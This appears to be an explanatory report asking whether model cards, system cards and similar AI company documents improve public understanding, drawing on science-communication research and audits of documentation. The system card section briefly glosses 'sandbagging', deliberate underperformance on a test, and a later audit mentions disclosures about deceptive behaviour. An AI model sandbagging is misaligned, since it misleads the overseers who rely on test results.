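# Do Model Cards and Other AI Company Documents Improve Public Understanding of AI?

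## What AI companies publish and what counts as understanding a model

A transparency document is any text in which an AI company describes a model, its tests, its rules or its intended behaviour. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The practice goes back to 2018, when researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that every machine-learning model should come with a short factual record. The large AI companies now publish such records with their major releases, and the law has required some of them to do so since 2025.

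AI companies publish documents about their models to help developers pick a suitable one, show regulators what tests took place, and tell the public what the systems can and cannot do. Public understanding is the hardest of these aims to check, because it requires evidence about whether readers have gained a more accurate picture of a model from the documents.

### Five kinds of document

A model card is a structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results, training data and known limits. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists more than fifty on its index page, *Model cards*. One of them, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), covers a model that makes and edits video. The card's first lines describe model cards as "intended to provide developers with essential, summarized information".

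A system card is the longer report that a company publishes with a major release, covering capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is over 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from hacking ability to the model's own welfare. Anthropic doesn't state in the introduction who the card is for, but few people outside the field will know terms such as "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance on a test). Anthropic announced version 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That version has its own system card, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) began working through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* two days after the announcement.

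Usage policies state what customers may and may not do with a model. Anthropic's policy prohibits some uses and sets additional requirements for other, high-risk uses. On its Transparency Hub, a website of plain-language summaries, Anthropic (2026) gives writing malware and spreading false information about how to vote as examples of prohibited uses. The most likely readers of such a policy are the people and businesses that have to follow it.

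A behaviour specification is a public statement of how a company wants its models to act. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "our public description of how we want our models to behave", so its audience is, at least nominally, the general public. In its 29 October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI rearranged the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

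Explanatory posts are the most accessible of the five. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety and security for its newest large model. It is on the company's general news blog, where any visitor can find it next to the product announcements. Google updated the model card on the same day. That month it also released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), a long technical document of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI call a system card. Anthropic also publishes at different levels of detail, and its Transparency Hub condenses its system cards into what the company calls "accessible highlights".

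### From model cards to system cards

The model card was a response to failures that came to light only after companies had put their models to use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper they presented in January 2019, recall the case of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. Commercial face recognition systems failed to detect Buolamwini's face, and Buolamwini's later research showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Anyone choosing a model had no standard way to learn of such weaknesses beforehand. The authors proposed a record of one to two pages with nine parts:

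- Model details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, and under what licence.
- Intended use: the uses and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses that fall outside the model's scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: how the developers measured performance, and why in that way.
- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results and the reasons for choosing them.
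- Training data: the same details for the data that shaped the model, as far as the developer can disclose them.
- Quantitative analyses: the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and the steps taken against them.
- Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests.

The main novelty was the breakdown of results by group. One sample card in the paper describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, a weakness that a single overall score would have hidden.

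Mitchell and colleagues hoped to reach seven kinds of reader: machine-learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology, people with some knowledge of machine learning, and "impacted individuals". People in the last group might use a card to understand a model that affects them, or to seek a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether any of these groups could use a card. They left the study of how different readers interpret the information to future work, and warned that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

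Google has since narrowed the audience for model cards. Its *Model Cards* page, a history of the format, describes current cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", while adding that regulators and end users can still draw useful insights from them. Google links the change to the growing complexity of the models. Yet the page opens by comparing AI documentation with nutrition facts for food and interaction warnings on medicines, which are meant for ordinary people.

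System cards grew out of a different complaint about the original format. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that describing one model gives an incomplete picture of a product that combines many. An image classifier may help flag harmful posts in one system and help choose what people see in another. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed an overview of the whole system, covering its components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data.

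Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand the card, but acknowledged that this was difficult because adding or deleting a single word could invalidate a technical explanation. Meta later published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram and made them available in 22 languages.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish "system cards", but these have little in common with Meta's. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the two companies' cards as accounts of a new model's capabilities, hazards and safety tests. Microsoft publishes similar information in its Transparency Notes, and Google in model cards with separate safety documents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the lack of a common format to confuse organisations that want to compare products. *Model Cards, System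 Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) makes a similar complaint about inconsistent use of the term "system card". The US telecommunications agency NTIA reserves the term for disclosures about entire systems, while a company may use it for a document about a family of models and the decision to release them.

### What the law requires

Some of this publishing is now mandatory. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send regulators a report on each of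 their most powerful models, and publish a summary of that report only if this helps assess or reduce the risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new model of this size, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A model card or system card can serve as the report. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the Californian act and the EU code.

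California's reports are partly for the public, whereas most of the European documentation goes to regulators and other businesses. Neither law requires a company to show that anyone has understood what it publishes.

### Functional and structural mental models

People who only use a model understand it if their picture of it lets them predict roughly which tasks it will do well, where it will fail and which requests it will refuse. Researchers call this picture a mental model. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a functional mental model, which covers what a system does and how to use it, from a structural one, which also covers how the system works.

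A user who knows that a chatbot writes good letters but sometimes invents references has functional knowledge, which is enough to make the user check references. A user who also knows that the chatbot builds its text from likely continuations, and does not necessarily look anything up, has structural knowledge. This user can guess that quotations and court rulings carry the same risk without having seen the chatbot get one wrong. In the documents, statements of intended use, usage policies and test results mostly help readers form functional mental models, while notes on architecture and training help them form structural ones.

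Teaching people how a system works, as well as how to operate it, may help them use it. In their review of earlier research, Rismani and colleagues cite a finding that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it in unsafe situations than drivers who know only the controls. Listeners who were told how a music recommender worked formed more accurate mental models of it and were happier with the results.

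In their own experiment, the researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. The "functional" group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the "structural" group watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammatical errors in some of the assistant's suggestions and expected the structural group to catch more of them. Results from a pilot with eight people had supported this expectation. Flawed suggestions made up 11% of those the structural group accepted, compared with 22% for the functional group. In the main study, the structural group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions.

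The paper suggests overtrust as a possible reason. The study is small, and knowing how a language model works is of limited help in spotting a misspelt word, so we shouldn't conclude that structural knowledge is harmful in general. But the study shows that a person can score higher on understanding and still supervise a system less well.

### From publication to use

A document can improve what lay users believe and do only if they come across it, read it, understand it, change their beliefs because of it, and use what they learned. A paragraph on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, for example, describes a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. The model gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones.

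Exposure means that a user of Sonnet 5.5 comes across this page or some account of it. Reading means getting as far as the paragraph on made-up facts. Comprehension means understanding that the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones because it declined to answer less often. Belief change means that the user then revises their view of how far to rely on the model's unaided memory. Use means acting on that view, for example by checking a date against another source before putting it into a school essay, or by asking a librarian instead of the model.

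If half of the users drop out at each of the chain's five links, about 3 in 100 (0.5⁵) complete it. The figures are invented, but compounding losses like these explain why a document can be clear and accurate and still leave the public's beliefs unchanged. They also limit what any single measurement can prove. Page views are evidence of exposure and a good quiz score is evidence of comprehension, but neither shows whether people changed their habits. Science-communication researchers use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that supplying correct facts is enough to correct people's beliefs.

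A reader can also understand a document and still misunderstand the model. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. If a model departs from it, a reader who assumes the text describes how the model actually behaves will have a false belief about the model.

### Trust and the calibration gap

Survey answers about trust are easy to misread. If people's trust in a model rises or falls after its company publishes a system card, whether the change is an improvement depends on how reliable the model is and how much they trusted it before. Too much trust leads people to accept wrong answers (over-reliance), and too little leads them to reject right ones (under-reliance), which wastes their time and sometimes means they miss a correct diagnosis of their problem.

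A more useful measure compares belief with fact. The calibration gap is the absolute difference between the accuracy that a user believes a model to have and its actual accuracy:

gap = |believed accuracy − actual accuracy|

Suppose a user believes that a model answers correctly 95 times in 100, when the true figure is 80. The user then reads a warning that the model makes mistakes and lowers the estimate to 60. The user was right to trust the model less, but the estimate is now off by 20 points instead of 15. In this example, the warning helps only if the new estimate is between 65 and 95. A bare statement that the model can make mistakes does not help the user choose an estimate in that range, but an error rate for the relevant kind of question might.

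A gap can shrink even if nobody has learned anything. If the company replaces the model with one that is right 92 times in 100, a user who still believes the figure is 95 is only 3 points off. Comparisons before and after reading therefore have to use the same model. Researchers also have to calculate each person's gap before averaging, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model is right 80 times in 100 and one user believes 95 while another believes 65, their average estimate is correct even though each is 15 points off.

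Accuracy also differs between tasks. If the same model correctly answers 95% of common questions and 50% of obscure ones, and two-thirds of all questions are common, its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who expects 80% everywhere is correct on average, but underrates the model by 15 points on common questions and overrates it by 30 on obscure ones, where mistakes are also harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to solve this problem for developers when they asked for results by group and condition. Lay users need the same kind of breakdown to know when to double-check an answer.

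## The deficit model and what science communication found

The deficit model combines two claims. The learning claim is that people who receive information learn from it. The attitude claim is that people who know more change their attitudes in the direction experts expect, which has usually meant towards support for the technology.

The learning claim and the attitude claim can each hold without the other. Someone may read about nuclear reactors and pass a test on them, but like nuclear power no better than before. Someone else may come to like it after meeting a friendly engineer, without learning any facts about it. In the chain from publication to use, the learning claim concerns exposure, reading and comprehension, and the attitude claim concerns belief change.

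Researchers who tested the deficit model mostly measured how favourable people were towards science, or how far they agreed with scientists. A good AI document does not have to make people more favourable towards AI, since some users already trust AI models too much. Findings from science communication are therefore indirect evidence about AI documents. They show how far information changes beliefs and under what conditions, but a positive attitude to AI does not indicate a small calibration gap.

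### The campaign for public understanding of science

The campaign gathered pace in Britain with *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer for the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *"The Public Understanding of Science" – a generation on* that scientists felt under attack during Margaret Thatcher's years in office, particularly those whose research had no immediate practical use. The Royal Society decided it had to do something about public ignorance and indifference. A wave of initiatives followed, whose organisers told scientists they had a duty to communicate and urged media outlets to carry more science.

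*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes a quiz that Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant's group in Britain developed in 1988 to measure public knowledge of science. It asks people whether statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made" and "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" are true or false. Surveys in many countries have since used versions of it. Europeans and Americans did badly, and many people thought the low scores explained public doubts about nuclear energy and genetic engineering.

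Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) point out that the deficit diagnosis supported demands for better science teaching, but also suited officials who preferred to decide without the public, since an ignorant public would have no standing to take part. By 2000 a UK government report on attitudes to science had turned away from the deficit model, and expressed the hope that scientists would consider how to inform debate about the aspects of science that concern the public. The Royal Society's *Science for society* (2026) describes a dramatic shift towards two-way dialogue since 1985, and adds that many of the problems identified in the Society's 1985 report still feel relevant.

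### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known case against the deficit model comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on in-depth interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who received a great deal of expert advice over the following months. These farmers have to sell their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the scarce valley grass runs out.

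Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the fallout as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists said it would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms were then under restriction. In Cumbria the restricted area shrank within three months from about 500 farms to 150, but those 150 were still under restriction when Wynne wrote. Scientists kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs, saying contamination would soon fall. Farmers who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

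The predictions failed because the scientists had used a model for the wrong type of soil. In alkaline clay, caesium binds chemically to the soil, so plants can't take it up, and sheep are exposed only once. The Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Plant roots absorbed it, sheep ate the plants, and the cycle repeated. The scientists worked this out over the next two years, while contamination levels stayed high.

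The scientists also made mistakes about farming. To test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, they spread it on plots of fell and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open land would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. One official suggested that sheep could eat straw, and experts advised farmers to keep lambs for longer on the cleaner valley pastures, where one farmer said the grass would be "reduced to a desert in days".

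Many farmers came to doubt even the experts' account of where the caesium came from. The Sellafield nuclear complex lies close to the most contaminated farms, and a reactor fire there in 1957 had spread radioactivity over much the same area, amid great secrecy. Scientists answered by pointing to the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which they called a fingerprint. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio rises as the material ages. It was typically about ten to one in material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. The scientists presented this evidence as decisive, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

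When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the fingerprint, many talked about the fire. The interviewers first thought the farmers were changing the subject, then realised they were judging the new claim by the record of the people making it. The farmers had also watched the measurements being taken. One described how 13 or 14 sheep failed a radiation check, but only three failed when they were checked again immediately. A union representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future."

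Wynne derived from the interviews a set of questions that lay people use to judge experts. A farmer can answer all of them without knowing any radiochemistry. Lay people ask whether the experts' predictions come true, whether their claims and experiments take account of what other people know, and whether their degree of certainty is believable. They also ask whether the experts accept criticism and admit errors, who employs them, and how the same institutions behaved in earlier affairs.

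Wynne goes further and concludes that trust depends on social relationships and identities, and that the farmers were defending their identity as specialists against experts who denied that they had any expertise. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education reviewer accepted the facts of the case but doubted that this interpretation was needed to explain them. The doubt is reasonable, because people who have repeatedly received wrong advice from the same source have good grounds for discounting its next advice, whatever their identity.

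The case is also weaker evidence against the attitude claim than its fame suggests. The deficit model is about what happens when people receive correct information, and much of what the farmers were told was false. The farmers also can't all have been entirely right, since some believed the authorities had known all along how long the contamination would last, while others thought the scientists were too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. The interviews do show that readers with direct experience of a subject will check a text against that experience, and that errors in one statement make them less likely to believe the next one from the same source.

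### How closely knowledge and attitudes go together

Interviews in one district can't show how common such reactions are. Allum and three co-authors looked for the general pattern in 193 nationally representative surveys, carried out in 40 countries over about 15 years from 1989. They used the raw data instead of published results, which let them treat every survey the same way and avoid the bias that arises when journals prefer striking findings.

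For each survey they fitted a regression, which estimates how attitude varies with knowledge among people of the same gender, age and education:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The researchers wanted the standardised value of b₁. A value of 0.08 means that people whose knowledge is one standard deviation higher have attitudes that are, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If attitude scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a difference of 0.8 points. Many surveys covered several topics, so the researchers obtained 499 estimates of b₁, which they combined.

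The average was 0.08. To test whether missing surveys might have produced this figure, Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero. The average fell to 0.05 but remained statistically significant. Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the estimates. About half of the variation depended on which kind of knowledge and which attitude a survey had paired, and the researchers could not fully explain the rest.

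| Knowledge | Attitude towards | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | about zero |
| General science | Environmental science | slightly negative |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | about 0.07 |

Knowing that ordinary tomatoes contain genes predicts a person's view of modified tomatoes a little better than knowing that the centre of the earth is hot, which barely predicts it. A shared subject doesn't fully explain the link between knowledge and attitudes, because knowledge of biology also went with favourable attitudes to environmental science, a result the researchers called strange. In an earlier British study that they review, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology were more likely to hold strong opinions, either for or against it. Averaging strong supporters and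 strong opponents together makes it look as if knowledge has no effect.

In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 144 countries using a 2018 survey. Knowledge and positive attitudes went together in all but one. The relationship is widespread but small, and it doesn't establish that knowledge improves attitudes, because people who already like science may learn more of it. Allum and colleagues offered no causal explanation.

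### Polarization over climate change

A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) looked for such effects in a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, then answered a science quiz and 14 mathematical word problems.

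People with higher scores in science literacy and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. These effects are tiny, but the deficit model predicts the opposite. If people underrate climate change because they don't understand the science, those with higher scores should be more worried.

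The researchers then sorted people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" accept marked differences in social rank and dislike collective interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and shared responsibility. The individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and the communitarians rated it at 7.4. This gap was wider among people with high scores, though it should have been narrower if it came from poor understanding. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among individualists (−0.12). Opinions on nuclear power diverged in the same way.

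Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can have a large effect on that person's friendships. An Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about global warming may be shunned by colleagues, and so may a Boston English professor who calls it a hoax. People with more knowledge and better reasoning skills are also better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

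The study can't confirm that explanation. It compared different people at one time and gave nobody new information, and the researchers asked for experiments. The correlations within the two groups are also small compared with the four-point gap between them. The quiz covered basic physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Given the results of Allum and colleagues, we shouldn't expect such general knowledge to predict opinions on a particular issue very well.

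Kahan nevertheless said in a 2012 press release, *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy*, that "more information can help solve the climate change conflict", provided that it comes in a setting where no group sees accepting the evidence as a betrayal.

### The case for information

Patrick Sturgis and Nick Allum, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, had partly defended the deficit model in 2004. They objected that surveys had become associated with the deficit model and interviews with its critics, although the choice of method doesn't determine which side is right. Using the 1996 British Social Attitudes Survey, they tested both sides' ideas together by looking at scientific knowledge and what they called contextual knowledge, a person's grasp of the politics, economics and regulation around science. Knowledge clearly mattered for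 attitudes, but the two kinds interacted, so the effect was more complicated than the deficit model implies.

*Attitudes to biotechnology* reached a similar result with a simulation that estimated what people would think of genetic science if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public. Opinions changed in the simulation, but how they changed depended on the application and on the person's place in society.

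Experiments make a stronger defence of the deficit model, because they can show that information changes beliefs. Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, argue that earlier researchers had looked at the wrong kind of knowledge. Most people have heard claims about melting ice and rival experts, but few have seen an explanation of how global warming works. Ranney and Clark argue that such an explanation can let people decide between competing authorities, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong.

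Sunlight reaches the earth mostly as visible light. The earth absorbs it and emits the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, which slows the energy's escape. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly and the earth warms.

Few of the 270 park visitors and community college students in a San Diego sample knew the mechanism of global warming. Twelve percent mentioned gases trapping heat, 3% named the greenhouse effect, and nobody correctly described the absorption of light. Yet 80% accepted that the earth was warming, most of them without knowing why it warms. Those who knew more about the mechanism were somewhat more likely to accept warming (a correlation of 0.22).

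Ranney and Clark then gave students in California and Texas a 400-word explanation. The share who could explain the difference between incoming and outgoing light rose from 20% to 56%. Acceptance of global warming also rose by about 14% of the remaining distance to the top of the scale.

Later experiments tested whether the change lasted. In an online version with 80 Berkeley students, the average knowledge score rose from 3.8 to 6.5 on a scale of 0 to 9, and was still 6.3 about four days later. Acceptance rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale of 1 to 9, then fell to 6.44. A version with 38 online workers gave similar results. In another experiment, 63 high-school students had 45 minutes of teaching spread over a week, and they still knew more after 34 days. Those who had also estimated and then learned six key climate statistics remembered roughly twice as much of the mechanism as those who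 had worked with unrelated numbers.

These experiments give good support to the learning claim and modest support to the attitude claim. In the online version with students, knowledge rose by 30% of the length of its scale and acceptance of global warming by about 4%. Many participants already accepted global warming, which left less room for change. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a large gain on a quiz means a large change of mind.

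Ranney and Clark found no polarization. Among the 38 online workers, the correlation between conservatism and the change in acceptance was −0.03. But with so few people, a true correlation of 0.1 in either direction could easily produce this result, and Kahan and colleagues found correlations of about that size. The experiments rule out that explanations generally backfire, but some groups may still respond less than others.

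The samples were mostly students, and most of the evidence comes from comparing the same people before and after reading. All of them read the text because researchers asked them to, so the experiments start with people already reading, while many public documents are never read.

Two further experiments gave people numbers instead of explanations. When 38 online workers estimated seven representative climate statistics and then saw the true values, their acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8. Their confidence in their own knowledge fell from 5.2 to 4.2, because many of their guesses had been badly wrong. In the other experiment, 104 Berkeley students received misleading statistics, and both their acceptance and their confidence in their knowledge fell. Ranney and Clark's example of a misleading statistic is that the earth cooled by 0.2°F between 1940 and 1975, which is true but unrepresentative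 of a warming trend of more than 130 years. Accurate figures can therefore move beliefs away from the truth as well as towards it, which matters for any document whose publisher chooses the figures.

### The mental models approach

If some facts change beliefs and others don't, a writer needs a way to choose which to include. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed one at Carnegie Mellon University. Their book *Risk Communication* (2002) recommends that a text concentrate on what people "need to know but do not already". This rule keeps the deficit model's idea that people lack some facts they could use, but drops the assumption that experts know in advance which facts those are.

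Their work on radon illustrates this. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. A homeowner has to decide whether to test for it and, if the level is high, whether to pay for repairs.

To map what experts know, the team reviews the research, consults experts from every relevant field, and draws an influence diagram. In this chart, an arrow between two factors means that knowing one should change your estimate of the other. A diagram for radon would connect the ground under the house, ventilation, the indoor radon level, the time people spend in the house, and their risk of cancer. The diagram includes only the science that bears on the decision.

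**Interview lay people.** Interviewers start with open questions, so that people describe the subject in their own words, and use the diagram to make sure that they cover everything. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that such interviews found people thought radon contaminated a house permanently, like toxic waste, when the problem is easy to fix. Experts would not have thought to correct this belief, because they don't hold it themselves. The team then gives a questionnaire to a larger group to find out how common each belief is.

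The team compares the experts' picture with the public's. Morgan and colleagues warn that interviews and questionnaires usually turn up far more misconceptions than a short text can address, so the team has to choose the ones with the most serious consequences. For example, a homeowner who believes that radon damage is permanent has little reason to test, while not knowing radon's parent element does no harm. Experts have gaps too. In Kenya, food-safety specialists couldn't understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry until a study showed that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals.

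In the writing step, the draft builds on what readers already believe, fills the gaps and corrects the errors that could lead to a bad decision. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) lists mistakes that experts make at this step. Experts write at university level for people who read at elementary-school level, and they offer long lists of advice without saying which items matter most. They also use phrases such as "100-year flood", which many readers take to mean a flood that comes at regular intervals, when it means one with a 1% chance of happening every year. The UN's climate panel publishes a table of numerical meanings for terms such as "very likely", but many readers interpret these terms in their own way unless the number appears in the same text.

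Testing a draft on its intended readers shows what to revise. In a think-aloud test, readers say whatever comes to mind as they read, which exposes passages that they misread or that leave out what they were looking for. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) used this approach to design two radon brochures. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), compared three brochures using think-aloud tests, problems to solve, and a true-false quiz on which people could say how sure they were. The problems matter most, because a reader may recognise a true statement about radon and still not know what to do about a high reading. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that communicators often skip testing because they see no need for it, lack the skills or don't want to pay.

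The approach is expensive, and it works best where people share a decision and experts broadly agree on the facts. It also doesn't resolve distrust. Advisers who had interviewed the Cumbrian farmers first would have served them better, because the farmers would have raised the problems with fences and valley grass at once. But if no expert had noticed the error about the soil, even a clear, relevant and well-tested leaflet would have contained a false prediction.

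### What each view predicts about AI documents

According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor on a test of factual memory, but also slightly more wrong ones. If the deficit model is right, users who read this will learn from it and adjust how much they rely on Claude. More documents, with more detail and more readers, would then correct public misjudgement, and people who had read them would have smaller calibration gaps than similar people who had not.

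The meta-analysis is a reason to expect less from general AI literacy. Knowing what a neural network is would be a poor predictor of whether someone can judge how well a chatbot remembers dates, and knowing that chatbots make up facts about obscure subjects should be a better one. Ranney and Clark's results suggest that a short explanation of why chatbots do this could shift beliefs somewhat, and for longer than a few minutes. Later experiments have tested such explanations about AI itself. Ranney and Clark's findings on misleading statistics also suggest that a company could raise trust above the level its model deserves by publishing only the flattering results, even if they were all true.

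On Wynne's account, readers would first ask whether the company's earlier claims had held up, whether it admitted mistakes, and whether the text fitted their own experience. A history teacher who has seen a chatbot get dozens of dates wrong has local knowledge, much as the farmers did, and is unlikely to set it aside for an average over 41 subjects. The same paragraph would then affect readers differently depending on who published it, and one discredited assurance would make them trust the company's later documents less.

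Kahan's explanation applies only where a belief marks a person as a member of a group. A belief about how often a model gets historical dates wrong is unlikely to do that. Beliefs about whether AI companies deserve trust, or whether governments should restrict them, could come to do so, and then the people who had read the most might disagree the most.

The mental models approach gives the least reason to expect system cards to inform the public. A 200-page report organized by the developer's tests helps lay users with few of the decisions they have to make. A single page about when to check an AI's answers should help more, if its writers first interview users about when they check answers now.

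An experiment could separate these predictions. Researchers could give one group of users an extract from a system card, a second group a text of the same length developed through interviews and testing, and a third group nothing. They would vary the company named on each text and measure the error in each person's estimate of the model's accuracy before and after. If the two texts worked equally well, the interviews would not have been worth the money. If the company's name made more difference than the text, better writing alone would not be enough.

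## What the documents contain and whether people read such texts

A document can help people judge a model only if it includes facts about where the model fails. Researchers have mostly looked for such facts by listing the topics a good document should cover and recording which ones appear. They have found that developers write more about how they built a model than about its weaknesses.

### What developers leave out

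The largest count of model cards is now out of date. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of 1 October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards included most of the popular ones and accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

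The average card was 191 words long. Software searched each card for keywords that indicate a particular section, with these results:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations, and only 27.2% of those sections described a weakness of the model, which comes to about 5% of all cards. Other limitations sections discussed gaps in the training data or carried disclaimers such as "not intended for production". Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to report separate results for different groups of people.

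Model cards in newer samples look better. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found that about 65% of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned safety tests, though often superficially, and more than 90% covered the model's architecture. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword check found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. These samples are small and their categories differ from those of Liang and colleagues, so it's hard to tell how much practice has improved.

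The 100 cards in the Atlas also had little structure in common. Together with the documents for five leading models, they used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. A reader who knows where one developer describes a model's proper uses has to search again in the next developer's card. The large companies emphasise different subjects. Meta devoted much of its Llama 4 documentation to subjects such as the environmental footprint and safeguards, while OpenAI wrote most about safety tests of GPT-5.

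Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each topic, a program searched the web, and three language models voted on whether the results contained detailed information, a vague mention or nothing. Information about hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, was worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 in total. The models lost 124 of those points, compared with 148 out of 200 for deceptive behaviour and 116 out of 200 for child safety. These figures are rough because a search that misses a page lowers the score, but they suggest that developers often say little about hallucinations, the weakness that matters most to someone who asks a chatbot for facts.

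A group of academic researchers has scored the companies by hand since 2023. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two years are hard to compare because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies, but some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in the 2024 edition but not in the 2025 edition.

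The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which make the best-known chatbots, scored much lower, in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

The Atlas and the index can give the same company very different marks. The Atlas puts xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, among the best, at about 80%, while the index gives it 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. This is probably partly because they measure different things. Almost half of the Atlas score depends on safety tests and serious risks, while 34 of the index's 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model. A company's index score therefore doesn't reliably show whether it publishes much of what a user needs.

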